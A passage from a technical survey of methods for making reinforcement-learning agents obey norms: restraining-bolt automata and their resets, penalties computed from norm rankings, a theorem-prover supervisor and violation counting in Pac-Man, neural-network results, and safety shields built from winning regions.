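The proof requires truth and compliance to match for the negation too. Without that requirement, $\Box(q \rightarrow p)$ correctly describes the runs that comply with "$p$ is obligatory when $q$", but it is still not the obligation itself. When the merchant takes wood, the description becomes false but the ban stays in force, which is why taking the wood is a violation.

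A single description of compliance also fails for contrary-to-duty norms, as it did for the duty to return to the safe area. Neufeld and colleagues gave the merchant two "pacifist" norms: keep out of dangerous areas, and if you are in one, negotiate by handing over your goods. On their map, the merchant can't get away from home without crossing a dangerous area. They considered two ways to put both norms into one formula:

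- If a run has to obey every norm, the merchant has to stay near home.
- If a run may break a norm as long as it fulfils the backup duty, the best route leads through both dangerous areas on the map, with the merchant handing over its goods.

The intended behaviour is to cross the first area, because there is no other way, hand over the goods, and avoid the second area. Neither formula produces this behaviour, but restraining bolts can, because each norm has its own formula and number.

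### Penalties and resets

The 2024 paper keeps the automata but punishes violations instead of rewarding compliance. In a *normative restraining bolt*, each formula describes a violation, and the agent receives a penalty when the formula becomes true. The penalty corresponds to the sanction in Anderson's reduction. The violation formula is the negation of the compliance formula. For example, negating $\Box(b \rightarrow a)$ gives $\Diamond(b \wedge \neg a)$, the violation condition given earlier for a punctual obligation. Negation also gives the violation conditions for maintenance and achievement obligations.

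In the single-tree example, a penalty $p$ for taking wood makes the lawful policy better than the unlawful one if $p$ is above 103.14, the same lower bound as before. There is no longer an upper bound, because the merchant gets no reward for waiting among the bandits. The reward for compliance was in effect this penalty plus a reward of $r$ for every step the merchant stayed in the game, which gave it a reason to stall.

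Neufeld and colleagues also add the merchant's chosen action to the labels. In the 2022 version, formulas could refer only to states, so a ban on cutting wood became a ban on moving from a state with a tree to a state with cut wood. This would also have stopped the merchant from walking from a tree to a neighbouring cell where cut wood already lay.

Every violation formula starts with "eventually", so once it is true it stays true. Left alone, the automaton would remain in its accepting state, and the merchant would pay the penalty on every later step whatever it did. It would also have no reason to avoid a second violation. The automaton therefore has to reset after each violation, and there are two rules for this:

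- For punctual and achievement obligations, it goes back to its starting state.
- For maintenance obligations, it goes back to the state it was in just before the violation.

The first rule applies to the frozen-lake norm "if you are outside the safe area, be back before the timer runs out". This is an achievement obligation with "unsafe" as its trigger, "safe" as the required fact and the end of the timer as its deadline. Its automaton has three states, here called clear, pending and violated:

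| Current state | Labels at this step | Next state |
|---|---|---|
| clear | safe | clear |
| clear | unsafe, time left | pending |
| clear | unsafe, time up | violated, then reset to clear |
| pending | safe, time left | clear |
| pending | unsafe, time left | pending |
| pending | time up | violated, then reset to clear |

Suppose the agent leaves the safe area at step 1, the timer runs out at step 5 and the agent gets back at step 8. At step 5 the automaton registers a violation and resets. The total number of violations depends on how the designer defines "time up". If the label is true only at step 5, the automaton returns to "pending" at step 6 and no further deadline arrives, so the count is one. If the label stays true from step 5 on, the agent is also outside with its time up at steps 6 and 7, so the count is three.

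The sunset label stays true all night, but the merchant incurs no repeated penalties on the road because the deadline norm triggers only when the merchant is at home. A designer who wants one violation per trip on the lake can similarly use "has just left the safe area" as the trigger.

An achievement obligation needs the automaton to reset to the start after a missed deadline. If it went back to "pending" instead, a lasting "time up" label would produce a violation at every later step, even after the agent had returned. The condition also has a loophole, because an agent that falls into a hole at step 3 never reaches the deadline and so does not violate the norm.

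Maintenance obligations need the other rule. For example, an agent is under the norm "once past the strip, stay in the safe area until you reach the goal". It passes the strip at step 1, is on unsafe tiles at steps 2, 3 and 5 and safe tiles at steps 4 and 6, and reaches a safe goal tile at step 7. The norm is triggered only once, because the agent passes the strip only once.

| After a violation, the automaton | Steps counted as violations | Count |
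|---|---|---|
| stays in its accepting state | 2, 3, 4, 5, 6, 7 | 6 |
| goes back to its starting state | 2 | 1 |
| goes back to the state before the violation | 2, 3, 5 | 3 |

Only the last count equals the number of steps outside the safe area. With a reset to the start, the agent could leave repeatedly after the first violation, because the automaton would not count another violation until the agent passed the strip again.

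Neufeld and colleagues tested the method with three sets of norms and chose the penalties by hand. Under the pacifist norms, the merchant lost 5 points for being in a dangerous area and 120 for not handing over its goods when attacked. The researchers also forced it to keep moving towards the market, so that it could not avoid the first dangerous area by staying near home. The merchant handed over its goods in the first area and avoided the second, although that meant fewer resources. Without the resets, it would have had no reason to avoid the second area.

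Another norm forbade taking wood, except when the merchant had none. The merchant lost 100 points for taking wood, and a second formula gave the 100 points back when the exception applied. The merchant took wood once. In the last test, it was supposed to reach the market before sunset, with a penalty of 50 for being late, and it took a shorter and less profitable route.

Each result is a single path on one map without chance events, after 5,000 training episodes. The paths show that the method can express these norms and that an agent can learn them, but they give little evidence of how often training would succeed on a slippery lake, where some violations are accidents.

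### Computing the penalties from a ranking

Choosing penalties by trial and error becomes harder as norms are added, especially if they conflict. A designer is more likely to know which norm matters most than how many points to deduct for violating each one. Neufeld, Ciabattoni and Tulcan's *Combining MORL with Restraining Bolts to Learn Normative Behaviour* (2025) therefore computes the penalties from a ranking of the norms. (MORL is multi-objective reinforcement learning, in which an agent has several separate reward signals.) The paper won a distinguished paper award at IJCAI, a major AI conference.

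Each norm is a separate objective with a reward of −1 per violation, and the merchant's trade is another objective. The agent learns a table of values for each objective and chooses actions by the weighted sum of these values. The trade has a weight of 1, and each norm's weight is its penalty. The objectives are strictly ranked, like the levels of weak constraints in answer set programming, with the trade last.

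The paper proves three main results about this set-up:

- If the norms don't conflict, there is a policy that minimises the violations of every norm at once. "Don't conflict" has an exact meaning here: in every state, at least one action is optimal for all the norms.
- If they do conflict, any complete ranking of the norms still has a policy that is best in the order of the ranking.
- With the computed penalties, every policy that earns the highest total reward is best in that order.

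These results concern optimal policies, so they don't guarantee anything about an agent that is still learning. They also concern the *discounted* number of violations. With a discount factor of 0.9, two violations seven steps from now count as $2 \times 0.9^7 \approx 0.96$, slightly less than one violation now. An unavoidable violation counts for less the longer the agent puts it off, so a mild form of stalling is still optimal under a strict ranking. A merchant that has to cross a dangerous area to reach the market by sunset should enter it as late as the deadline allows, if it has somewhere to wait.

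The computation takes place before training and has two stages. The first is *convex hull value iteration*, an algorithm that Barrett and Narayanan published in 2008. It finds all the policies that would be optimal under some choice of penalties, along with their expected violations of each norm and their expected income. One of these policies, $\pi^*$, is best according to the ranking. The second stage is a linear program, which looks for the smallest penalties that make $\pi^*$ come out ahead:

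$$\min\; r_1 + \dots + r_N \quad \text{subject to} \quad \vec w \cdot \vec V^{\pi^*}(s_0) \;\ge\; \vec w \cdot \vec V^{\pi}(s_0) + \epsilon \;\text{ for every other policy } \pi.$$

Here $s_0$ is the starting state, $\vec V^{\pi}$ lists policy $\pi$'s value for each objective, $\vec w$ contains the penalties $r_1$ to $r_N$ and the trade's weight of 1, and $\epsilon$ is a small margin. On the grid with the forbidden strip, which has one norm and two routes worth considering, the program would return the penalty of about 0.25 found earlier.

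There were three experiments with the merchant:

| Norms, with computed penalties | What the merchant did |
|---|---|
| reach the market before sunset (15.5); avoid dangerous areas (57.5) | crossed one dangerous area to arrive in time, avoided the second |
| avoid dangerous areas (2.9); hand over goods if attacked (67.7) | handed over its goods in the first area, avoided the second |
| take no wood (88.1), with an exception from step 15 if it has none (−88.1) | left the first tree alone, took wood from the second, then no more |

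In the first experiment, the norms conflicted because every route to the market led through a dangerous area. The deadline had the higher rank but the lower penalty, probably because the merchant already earned money at the market. The penalty for lateness only had to add to that incentive, while the penalty for entering dangerous areas had to outweigh the resources beyond them. The size of a penalty is therefore not a reliable measure of a norm's importance. In the second experiment, the ranking made no difference. Both penalties were a little over half the 5 and 120 that the same researchers had earlier chosen by hand for these norms.

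With only the ban on dangerous areas in force, the merchant circled near its home until the episode ended. Penalties alone give an agent no reason to do anything. *RLVP* (2026) recommends penalising specific bad actions that a program can check, such as executing a destructive command, and never a mere lack of progress, since an agent can most easily avoid unproductive steps by taking none. The deadline norm goes against this advice by penalising an omission, but the merchant can't avoid this penalty by staying at home, because it would still miss the sunset deadline.

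The third experiment tested norms that change during an episode. Each norm has its own table of values, so the designer can suspend a norm by setting its weight to zero, without retraining the agent. At most, the designer has to rerun the linear program, but not the computationally intensive first stage. However, the stored values describe what will happen if the agent keeps following its old policy, so reweighting them does not always produce the best policy for the new set of norms.

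The main obstacle is the time and memory the first stage needs. For the two conflicting norms, it took about two and a half hours on one core of a server processor and up to 256 GB of memory, on a map small enough for a table of values. In the worst case, the number of policies it has to keep is the number of actions raised to the power of the number of states. Even a lake of 16 tiles with four actions and no norms could have $4^{16}$ policies, or more than four billion. Each norm multiplies the number of states by the size of its automaton. Many of the resulting states never occur, so the time and memory actually needed are well below the worst case.

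Q-learning works without the transition probabilities, but the method loses this advantage because its first stage uses value iteration, which needs them. Computing the penalties already involves evaluating the policy that the agent is then supposed to discover by trial and error. For a map this small, the designer could use that policy and skip the training.

A version for neural networks, tested in Pac-Man, replaces the exact computation with a search. It also relaxes the strict ranking of norms, because an agent that always faces some risk of breaking its top norm may ignore all the others. A normative restraining bolt tolerates a violation only where the other norms account for it, for instance through an exception or a conflict with a higher norm, and the designer may not have foreseen every case. *Built to Behave* (Tulcan, 2026) extends the method by treating norms as expressions of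 human values and permitting a violation whenever the values behind the norms justify it.

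## Pac-Man: exceptions, conflicts and priorities between norms

In the arcade game Pac-Man, the player moves through a maze eating food pellets worth 10 points each. Clearing the maze earns 500 points, being caught by one of two wandering ghosts loses 500, and every step loses 1. A few larger "power pellets" scare the ghosts for a while, and Pac-Man can then eat them for 200 points each, so an agent trained only on the score hunts the ghosts. In 2019, Noothigattu and colleagues added an ethical rule that a "vegan" Pac-Man must not eat ghosts. Researchers at TU Wien have since added an exception to this ban, a duty that conflicts with it, and a duty that applies after a violation. Because the ghosts move at random, Pac-Man can't always avoid a violation, and a ranking of norms that works on the merchant's fixed map can fail badly here.

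### Four norms

| Norm | Content | Type |
|---|---|---|
| `vegan` | do not eat a ghost | prohibition |
| `permBlue` | blue ghosts may be eaten | permission, an exception to `vegan` |
| `hungry` | eat a ghost before the score reaches 100 | achievement obligation |
| `penalty` | after eating a ghost, give up a turn by standing still | contrary-to-duty obligation |

The first two norms together make Pac-Man "vegetarian": it may eat the blue ghost but not the orange one. (In the papers from 2021 and 2022, "vegetarian" has the opposite meaning, with blue ghosts forbidden and orange ones allowed.)

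With two power pellets in the maze, Pac-Man has two chances to eat each ghost. It can therefore violate `vegan` up to four times in a game and the vegetarian ban up to twice, but `hungry` only once. If `vegan` and `hungry` are both in force and `hungry` ranks higher, Pac-Man does best by eating exactly one ghost. Adding `permBlue` removes the conflict, because eating a blue ghost then satisfies `hungry` without violating any norm.

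The deadline in `hungry` is tight. If Pac-Man eats a pellet at every step, each one adds a net 9 points, so the twelfth takes the score past 100. Eating a ghost fulfils the duty but also takes the score past 100 on the same step, which would be too late under a literal reading of the achievement condition given earlier. The trained agents' low violation counts suggest that the program treats this as compliance.

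### A supervisor that filters moves

In 2021, Neufeld, Bartocci and colleagues, in *A Normative Supervisor for Reinforcement Learning Agents*, placed a checking module between a trained agent and its moves. Before every move, this *normative supervisor* does the following:

1. It translates the situation into logical facts: where Pac-Man and the ghosts are, whether the ghosts are scared and which moves are available.
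2. A theorem prover called SPINdle combines these facts with the norms and derives which moves are forbidden.
3. The supervisor removes the forbidden moves, and the agent takes the remaining move with the highest learned value.
4. If no move remains, the supervisor offers the least bad ones.

The prover uses *defeasible deontic logic*, in which a conclusion can hold by default but give way to an exception. "Eating ghosts is forbidden" is one such default. A permission to eat blue ghosts is a *defeater*, a rule that blocks the ban for blue ghosts but proves nothing by itself. If two rules conflict, a *superiority relation* specifies which one prevails.

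The ban is on eating, but the agent can only move in four directions or stop. *Constitutive norms* connect the two by defining what counts as what. For example, moving north counts as eating a ghost if a scared ghost is at most one cell away from the cell to the north. This definition is cautious because the ghost may move elsewhere. The supervisor therefore rules out every move that could end in a violation, including many that would not.

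Sometimes every move could end in a violation. Neufeld, Bartocci and colleagues (2022), in *Enforcing ethical goals over reinforcement-learning policies*, describe two such traps: a corridor with a scared ghost on each side, and a dead end with a scared ghost at the exit. To find the least bad move, the supervisor assumes each move in turn to be obligatory and computes

$$\text{score} = \text{rules applied} - \text{rules defeated}.$$

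In one recorded game, a scared ghost was directly east of Pac-Man and another was around a corner to the northwest. Under `vegan` alone, going east, going west and stopping had equal scores. The researchers then added the norm "if you eat a ghost, do so while standing still", modelled on Forrester's gentle murder. Moving now broke two norms and stopping broke only one, so the supervisor allowed only stopping.

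Under the original ban, the supervisor reduced the number of ghosts eaten per game from 1.74 to 0.043 over 1,000 games in a large maze, and the agent still won 91% of the time. The same kind of supervised agent had eaten none in the first tests, but those ran for only 100 games, which may be too few to reveal rare traps.

The supervisor missed one kind of violation. If Pac-Man and a ghost enter a power pellet's cell on the same step, the game first makes the ghost scared and then has Pac-Man eat it. When the supervisor checked the move, the ghost was still dangerous, so no norm applied. The supervisor therefore recorded no violation, even though the game log shows an eaten ghost. The supervisor also saves a report whenever it finds no lawful move. These reports and the eaten ghost led the researchers to add a norm that keeps Pac-Man away from four risky spots when a ghost is near.

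A stricter norm did much more harm. Neufeld and colleagues banned Pac-Man from the power pellets so that the ghosts would never become edible. Pac-Man ate no ghosts but won only 13.9% of its games, although it can clear the maze without touching a power pellet. The banned cells created new dead ends, where Pac-Man let a dangerous ghost catch it instead of breaking the norm. The agent had also learned its values without the ban, so it often still rated a move through a banned cell highest. Without that move, its next choice was sometimes to stand still, and Pac-Man got stuck. When the researchers extended the ban to areas that also contained food, Pac-Man never won.

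Permissions can also make a violation count misleading. In one variant, a Pac-Man that has violated the ban on eating ghosts is then permitted to eat more. Over 1,000 games it ate 97 ghosts but committed only 55 violations. Ordinary vegan Pac-Man had at most 43 violations. The researchers suspect that the agent learned from the rewards for permitted ghosts to get into traps more often, though the difference in violations is small enough to be chance.

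### From a yes-or-no verdict to a count

An agent that learns with the norms can avoid traps instead of only reacting to them. *Reinforcement Learning Guided by Provable Normative Compliance* (Neufeld, 2022) therefore used the theorem prover during training, with a second reward signal of −1 whenever the agent chose a forbidden move. The table shows results from 1,000 games in a 5×3 maze with one ghost.

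| Agent trained on | Supervisor during play | Games won | Ghosts eaten per game |
|---|---|---|---|
| score only | no | 68.5% | 0.851 |
| score only | yes | 46.6% | 0 |
| score and norm | no | 82.0% | 0.142 |
| score and norm | yes | 86.3% | 0.001 |

Training with the norm improved the agent's play and removed most violations, and the supervisor caught nearly all the rest. Using either method alone worked less well than combining them.

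Every forbidden move brings the same signal of −1, however many norms it breaks, which is a problem when every option breaks at least one. For example, once the merchant with the two pacifist norms is in a dangerous area, it has broken the first norm whatever it does. Handing over its goods, as the second norm requires, therefore brings the same −1 as fighting, but fighting lets it keep the goods. The merchant that Neufeld (2024) trained with this signal in *Learning Normative Behaviour Through Automated Theorem Proving* fought rather than hand over its goods.

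The remedy in the 2024 paper is *violation counting*. For a given state and action, the prover lists everything that is obligatory, and the program counts each obligation whose fulfilment the prover cannot derive. Fighting in the dangerous area now has a count of two and handing over the goods a count of one. The agent chooses its action in three steps:

1. Keep the actions with the best learned value for compliance, which takes future violations into account.
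2. Of these, keep the ones with the fewest violations now.
3. Of these, take the one that is best for the main task.

With this rule, the merchant handed over its goods. On another map, it entered a dangerous area because the way around it led through two others.

The new definition of a violation also handles duties that an agent can fulfil in several ways. Suppose the merchant can negotiate either by unloading its goods or by singing. The original supervisor had to derive a ban on each wrong action, and any direct translation of this case made both unloading and singing obligatory. The merchant can do only one thing at a time, so each duty forbade the other action. The counting program only checks whether the merchant has negotiated.

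However, the count only breaks ties between moves whose learned values in the first step are exactly equal. Such ties occur easily in a small game without chance events, but hardly ever with a neural network's estimates. The learned value still reflects whether a move broke any norm, not how many it broke. Other things being equal, the agent therefore prefers a plan with one move that breaks five norms to a plan with two moves that break one each. Neufeld also points out that all violations have equal weight and that the logic cannot express deadlines.

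Calling a theorem prover at every step is slow, so Neufeld also computed the counts in advance for every combination of labels and actions. This took half a second for the merchant and cut training time by 99.5%. The number of combinations doubles with every label the norms mention, so this shortcut could be impractical for a long list of norms.

The *Normative Narrator* of Neufeld and van Berkel uses violation counts both to restrict an agent's choices and to explain them. In their example, a passenger asks a taxi to go east to a hotel, but a hurricane has struck and the taxi goes west towards a shelter. The available actions tie for the fewest violations, so the program compares the values behind the norms they break. Going east neglects Safety, which the designer has ranked above Duty, the value neglected by going west. The passenger can read this comparison and the chain of rules that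 led from "hurricane" to "emergency" to the obligation to be somewhere safe. The restrictions reduced the share of episodes in which the taxi delivered its passenger from 98% to 55%, in part because it sometimes waited in a safe place until time ran out.

### Neural networks and conflicting norms

In 2026, Neufeld and colleagues trained neural networks to play Pac-Man under all four norms. They replaced the supervisor with the normative restraining bolts from the merchant experiments. The bolts' automata can handle the deadline in `hungry`, which the supervisor's logic cannot.

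The maze is 5 by 18 cells and contains 55 food pellets and two power pellets. The network's input is 83 facts about the game, such as the ghosts' positions and the nearest food, plus one number for each automaton state, which is 1 if the automaton is in that state and 0 otherwise.

The study compared two standard algorithms, DQN and PPO. DQN (deep Q-network) is Q-learning with a neural network in place of the table, while PPO adjusts the action probabilities directly. To find suitable penalties, a search program tried 100 combinations of penalties between 50 and 5,000 points for each set of norms and trained five policies with each combination. One of the longer training runs takes about five hours on a single processor core, so a search with such runs takes around 2,500 core-hours. As a check, the researchers ran the search on the merchant's map, where the penalties it found differed from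 those of the exact method but led to the same behaviour.

The final results come from 20 new policies trained per setting, each tested in 10,000 games. The table gives averages per game. "Forbidden ghosts" means all ghosts under `vegan` and orange ghosts under the vegetarian norms.

| Norms in force | Algorithm | `hungry` violations | Forbidden ghosts eaten | Games won | Score |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
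| none | DQN | 0.65 | 3.71 | 84% | 1,490 |
| none | PPO | 0.73 | 3.64 | 85% | 1,498 |
| vegan | DQN | – | 0.009 | 93% | 869 |
| vegan | PPO | – | 0.005 | 89% | 839 |
| vegetarian | DQN | – | 0.053 | 90% | 1,214 |
| vegetarian | PPO | – | 0.024 | 88% | 963 |
| hungry | DQN | 0.121 | – | 82% | 1,438 |
| hungry | PPO | 0.056 | – | 83% | 1,441 |
| hungry, vegan | DQN | 0.406 | 0.093 | 18% | 44 |
| hungry, vegan | PPO | 0.036 | 1.032 | 82% | 909 |
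| hungry, vegetarian | DQN | 0.173 | 0.206 | 89% | 1,223 |
| hungry, vegetarian | PPO | 0.048 | 0.400 | 86% | 1,194 |
| hungry, vegan, penalty | DQN | 0.119 | 0.860 | 77% | 856 |
| hungry, vegan, penalty | PPO | 0.033 | 1.099 | 90% | 1,030 |

The vegan agents almost stopped eating ghosts. DQN's score fell from 1,490 to 869, mostly because the norm forbids eating ghosts, which accounts for 800 of the 1,795 possible points. A vegan agent can therefore score at most 995. The vegan DQN agent reached 87% of its maximum, while the agent without norms reached 83% of its own. The vegan agent also won more games, probably because hunting ghosts is risky.

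With permission to eat blue ghosts, DQN ate 1.90 of the possible two per game, while PPO ate only 0.73. According to Neufeld and colleagues, the likely reason is that the chosen input makes it hard for PPO to tell the ghosts apart, so it tended to leave both alone. Neufeld's 2022 experiments had a similar problem. The input contained only the number of ghosts nearby, so the agent couldn't perceive when permission to eat one colour applied, and the permission changed nothing until each ghost had its own input.

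When `hungry` and `vegan` conflicted, PPO came close to the ideal of one ghost per game. It missed the deadline in 3.6% of games and ate more than one ghost in 5.6%. DQN won only 18% of its games, and its violation count for `hungry` makes it look better than it was. The count was 0.406 per game, which leaves about 59% of games without a violation. But DQN ate only 0.093 ghosts per game, so it can have eaten one in at most 9% of games. In at least half of all games, then, Pac-Man ate no ghost and avoided a violation only because the game ended before it reached the 100-point deadline. An agent on the frozen lake can escape a deadline in the same way by falling into a hole.

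The comparison is somewhat unfair to DQN, because the search for penalties used PPO for this set of norms. But DQN also did much worse in earlier runs with hand-picked penalties.

Pac-Man almost always obeyed the duty to stand still after eating a ghost. PPO violated it 0.003 times per game, and DQN never did. Oddly, DQN won 77% of its games with this third norm, up from 18% without it, which the study doesn't explain. Each set of norms had its own search for penalties, so the improvement may come from better penalties rather than the extra norm.

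The researchers also trained DQN agents on greyscale, reduced-resolution images of the game, with the automaton states as additional input. The image-based vegan agent ate 0.0009 ghosts per game and won 88% of the time. The vegetarian agent ate 0.10 orange ghosts per game, about twice as many as with the detailed input, because scared ghosts turn pale and their colours become hard to distinguish. Under `hungry` alone, the image-based agent missed the deadline in 14% of games and won 65%, though in the best trial it missed the deadline in 7% and won 86%.

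Training on images failed for all three sets that combined `hungry` with other norms. The penalty for missing the deadline arrives long after the moves that caused it, while the penalty for eating a ghost is immediate, so the agent has trouble learning that it should eat one anyway. The game supplied the automata with correct labels, so even the successful image-based agents did not have to recognise violations from the images.

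### The case for and against a strict order

When `hungry` and `vegan` conflict, someone has to decide which norm takes priority. The simplest method is a strict order, like the one behind the merchant's computed penalties, where a lower norm only breaks ties between options that rank equally on the higher norms. A strict order also prevents many small benefits from outweighing a serious violation. If the top norm is "do not hit pedestrians", many people would reject any formula in which enough punctual arrivals make up for a collision.

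Neufeld and colleagues object to ranking norms in a strict order, using the example of a self-driving car whose highest norm is to avoid collisions. Every trip carries some risk of a collision and staying in the garage carries none, so under a strict order the car never leaves the garage. Better brakes or sensors don't help unless they reduce the risk to exactly zero. Lower norms affect the choice only when the options tie exactly on the higher ones, which hardly ever happens where chance is involved.

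When Neufeld applied a strict order to the large maze in 2022, Pac-Man behaved like this car and stayed at its starting position, where it could not violate anything. An agent that added up weighted values for the norm and the score won 92% of its games and ate 0.034 ghosts per game. Under the strict order, Pac-Man could in principle have complied while still playing, by clearing the maze without touching a power pellet. But the agent's estimates of future violations are approximate, and under a strict order even a tiny error in them can outweigh the entire score of the game.

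The garage example is a weaker objection to a strict order with a tolerance. Neufeld's method includes a threshold for the norm, which was set to zero violations, and policies that meet it count as equally good. With a tolerance of 0.01 ghosts per game, the vegan DQN agent would pass, and standing still would no longer have an advantage. However, like the cost limit in Safety Gym, a tolerance gives the agent no reason to reduce violations below the limit. Above the limit it still allows no trade-offs, so a policy with 0.011 ghosts per game ranks below one with 0.010, whatever else it achieves.

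### Trading one norm against another

The 2026 study uses a softer rule to choose among trained policies. It gives each policy the score

$$\zeta = \frac{\text{average game score}}{\text{highest possible game score}} + \sum_i b^{\,w(i)}\left(1 - \frac{\text{average violations of norm } i}{\text{most possible violations of norm } i}\right).$$

Here $w(i)$ is the rank of norm $i$, with 1 for the least important, and two norms can share a rank. The base $b$ is at least 1. The agent never receives this score during training. It learns from the penalties, and the search program uses $\zeta$ to identify which penalties led to the best behaviour.

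Suppose `hungry` has rank 2, the ban on orange ghosts has rank 1, and two policies have the same game score. In 100 games, policy A misses the `hungry` deadline 3 times and eats 80 orange ghosts. Policy B misses the deadline 5 times but eats 20 orange ghosts. Since Pac-Man can eat at most two orange ghosts per game, the norms contribute $0.97b^2 + 0.6b$ to A's score and $0.95b^2 + 0.9b$ to B's.

| $b$ | Policy A | Policy B | Choice |
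|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 5.08 | 5.60 | B |
| 10 | 103 | 104 | B |
| 15 | 227.25 | 227.25 | tie |
| 20 | 400 | 398 | A |

A strict order would rank A first because it does better on the higher-priority norm. The softer rule ranks A first only if $b$ is above 15. For any fixed set of policies that has a best one under the strict order, a large enough $b$ makes the softer rule rank that policy first too.

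At $b = 10$, the rule also favors the vegan DQN agent over one that stands still, even if we generously assume that the idle agent scores 0 points. The vegan agent's violations subtract only 0.02, while its game score adds 0.48. Standing still would rank higher only if $b$ were above about 220.

$b$ acts as an exchange rate between neighbouring ranks. At $b = 10$, missing one `hungry` deadline weighs as much as eating 20 orange ghosts. The rate also depends on the maze, because the formula divides each count by its maximum. With a third power pellet, Pac-Man could eat up to three orange ghosts per game, and one missed deadline would then weigh as much as 30, even though nobody had decided that orange ghosts matter less.

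Neufeld and colleagues used $b = 10$ throughout, then checked other values for the combination of `hungry` and the vegetarian norms. The preferred penalties changed at $b$ values of about 6.9, 11.5 and 61, so 10 was fairly close to a switching point. With larger values, the agent missed slightly fewer deadlines but ate many more orange ghosts.

The user is supposed to define the scoring rule, and the study gives no reason for choosing 10 beyond a preference for a fairly small value. The choice matters little in Pac-Man, but for a car it would determine how many minor violations weigh as much as one collision, and training data cannot settle that. In their 2022 paper on the supervisor, Neufeld and colleagues asked whether machine ethicists and engineers have the right to make such design decisions.

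An engineer doesn't have to ask people to pick a value for $b$, which means little to anyone outside the project. The search has already measured violations and game scores for 100 combinations of penalties, and a program can recompute $\zeta$ for any $b$ without new training. Usually only a few of these combinations are best for some value of $b$. The people affected could compare those few directly, in terms such as "two more missed deadlines and 60 fewer ghosts per 100 games". They could also reject all of them, which would mean searching again or changing the norms.

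## Shields and the Gardener game: enforcing norms while the agent acts

The normative supervisor in Pac-Man removes only moves that could break a norm on the next step. In a corridor with a scared ghost on each side, that is too late, because every move could end in a violation. A *shield* also blocks moves, but it keeps the agent away from situations that a program has worked out in advance can lead into such traps. Alshiekh, Bloem and colleagues adapted the idea for learning agents in *Safe Reinforcement Learning via Shielding* (2017), drawing on earlier work on reactive systems, which are programs that respond continually to their surroundings.

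### The winning region

The program treats safety as a game between the agent and its environment. The agent chooses a move, and the environment chooses one of that move's possible outcomes. The agent wins if it never enters a bad state. The *winning region* is the set of states from which the agent can win whatever the environment does, and the program finds it by elimination:

1. Start with every state that is not bad.
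2. Remove each state in which every move has at least one possible outcome outside the set.
3. Repeat step 2 until there is nothing left to remove.

The shield then allows a move only if all its possible outcomes are in the winning region.

Suppose a tile on Schmitt's frozen lake has a hole to its right, and its other three neighbours are in the winning region. As before, the agent slides to each side with probability 0.1.

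| Move | Chance of falling in | Shield |
|---|---|---|
| left | 0 | allows it |
| up | 0.1 | blocks it |
| down | 0.1 | blocks it |
| right | 0.8 | blocks it |

If there is a second hole to the left, moving up or down has a 20% chance of ending in a hole, and moving left or right has an 80% chance. No move from such a tile is safe, so the tile is outside the winning region and the shield has to keep the agent from reaching it.

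On the game's standard four-by-four map, this requirement spreads across almost the whole lake. The map is on the left below. On the right, each number gives the round in which the program removes that tile, and a plus sign marks each tile that remains.

```
S F F F      + + + +
F H F H      5 H 1 H
F F F H      4 3 2 H
H F F G      H 4 5 +
```

The tile between two holes is removed first. The tile below it now has a hole on its right and a removed tile above it, so it is removed next, and the others follow for similar reasons. Only the top row and the goal remain, and they are not connected. On each tile of the top row, the shield allows only the move up. The agent pushes against the edge of the grid and slides left and right until time runs out, without falling into a hole or reaching the goal.

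This result doesn't depend on the probabilities, so the winning region would be the same if the agent slipped only once in a million moves. But the risk it avoids is small. Without a step limit, an agent on Schmitt's ice could reach the goal about 99.7% of the time by choosing a move that can't end in a hole whenever such a move is available, and accepting the 20% risk only when it lands between the two holes.

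### What the guarantee depends on

A shield needs a model of the environment, but the model can be rough as long as it includes everything that might happen. Alshiekh and colleagues illustrate this with a 100-litre water tank that must never overflow or run dry. The designer knows only that an open valve lets in between one and two litres per second and that up to one litre per second flows out. The valve must keep its setting for at least three seconds after each switch. The shield therefore forbids opening the valve when the tank holds more than 93 litres, because three seconds at the maximum inflow could add six litres. Within these bounds, the learning agent can look for the most energy-efficient schedule.

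If the environment does something that the model rules out, the guarantee no longer holds. The construction counts such an event as a win for the agent, and from a won position every move is allowed. If a designer omits slipping from the model, the shield therefore stops restricting the agent after the first slip, for the rest of the run.

The shield can act before the agent chooses, by giving it a list of safe moves to pick from. It can also act afterwards: the agent proposes a move, or a ranking of several, and the shield replaces unsafe proposals. An agent trained in the second way may keep proposing unsafe moves, so the shield has to stay in place after training. While the shield works, the violation count is zero whatever the agent has learned, so the designer can learn more from the number of replaced moves.

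Alshiekh and colleagues tested shields in four settings. In a 9-by-9 grid world, a robot had to visit coloured areas in order without hitting walls or staying on a bomb for more than two consecutive steps. A simulated car had to drive round a block without touching the walls. Without a shield, it was still crashing at the end of training, while the shielded car never crashed and learned faster. In the video game Seaquest, the shield made a submarine surface before its oxygen ran out, with no loss of score. In the fourth setting, the water tank, shielded agents also learned faster. Computing a shield took at most about two seconds in the grid worlds, the car simulation and the tank, but these are small problems, and the grid-world shields had an exact model.

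### Shields that accept some risk

A designer who wants the agent to cross the standard map has to allow some chance of a fall. The usual probabilistic shield, called a *δ-shield*, compares each move's risk with that of the safest move. If δ is 0.5, a move may be at most twice as risky as the safest one. On the tile between two holes, this shield allows up and down and blocks left and right.

On the top row of the map, however, the safest move has no risk, so a limit of twice that risk is also zero. The δ-shield therefore also confines the agent to the top row. Another version allows a fixed amount of extra risk per move, which solves this problem but lets risk accumulate. If it allows an extra 10 percentage points, it permits each of five moves along a row of holes, and the agent has a 41% chance of falling in.

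In *Shields to Guarantee Probabilistic Safety in MDPs* (Markov decision processes), Heck, Macák and colleagues (2026) proved that a shield that keeps the total risk within a limit cannot also leave every safe policy alone. Suppose the limit is a 50% chance of death, and the agent slides with equal probability onto one of two tiles, each of which offers a harmless move and a fatal one. A policy that makes the fatal move on only one tile has exactly a 50% chance of death, so it is safe. A policy that makes the fatal move on both tiles always dies. The shield has to block at least one of the fatal moves to rule out the policy that always dies, but blocking either one interferes with a safe policy.

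Shields have difficulty enforcing limits on probabilities because a probability describes all the runs a policy might produce, and a shield has access only to the current run. Safety Gym's cost limits pose the same difficulty because they apply to an average over episodes.

One of their solutions starts from the classical shield and becomes more lenient with experience. The shield keeps a list of approved choices, each tied to the history that led to it. When the agent first proposes a risky choice, the shield blocks it. After the episode, a program calculates the highest total risk that any agent could reach using the approved choices plus the new one. If this is within the limit, the shield allows the choice from the next episode on. The update has to wait until the episode ends. If it happened immediately, the shield in the two-tile example would approve the fatal move on whichever tile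 the agent had reached, and so in effect on both.

The table shows results for agents that ignore safety. Each entry gives the probability of reaching a bad state, followed by the share of the agent's choices that the shield allowed. The corridor is a 5-by-3 grid with slippery cells and a pit. In the battery task, a device has to serve as many requests as it can before its power runs out.

| Task | Risk without shield | Limit | Classical shield | Fixed extra risk per move | Lenient shield |
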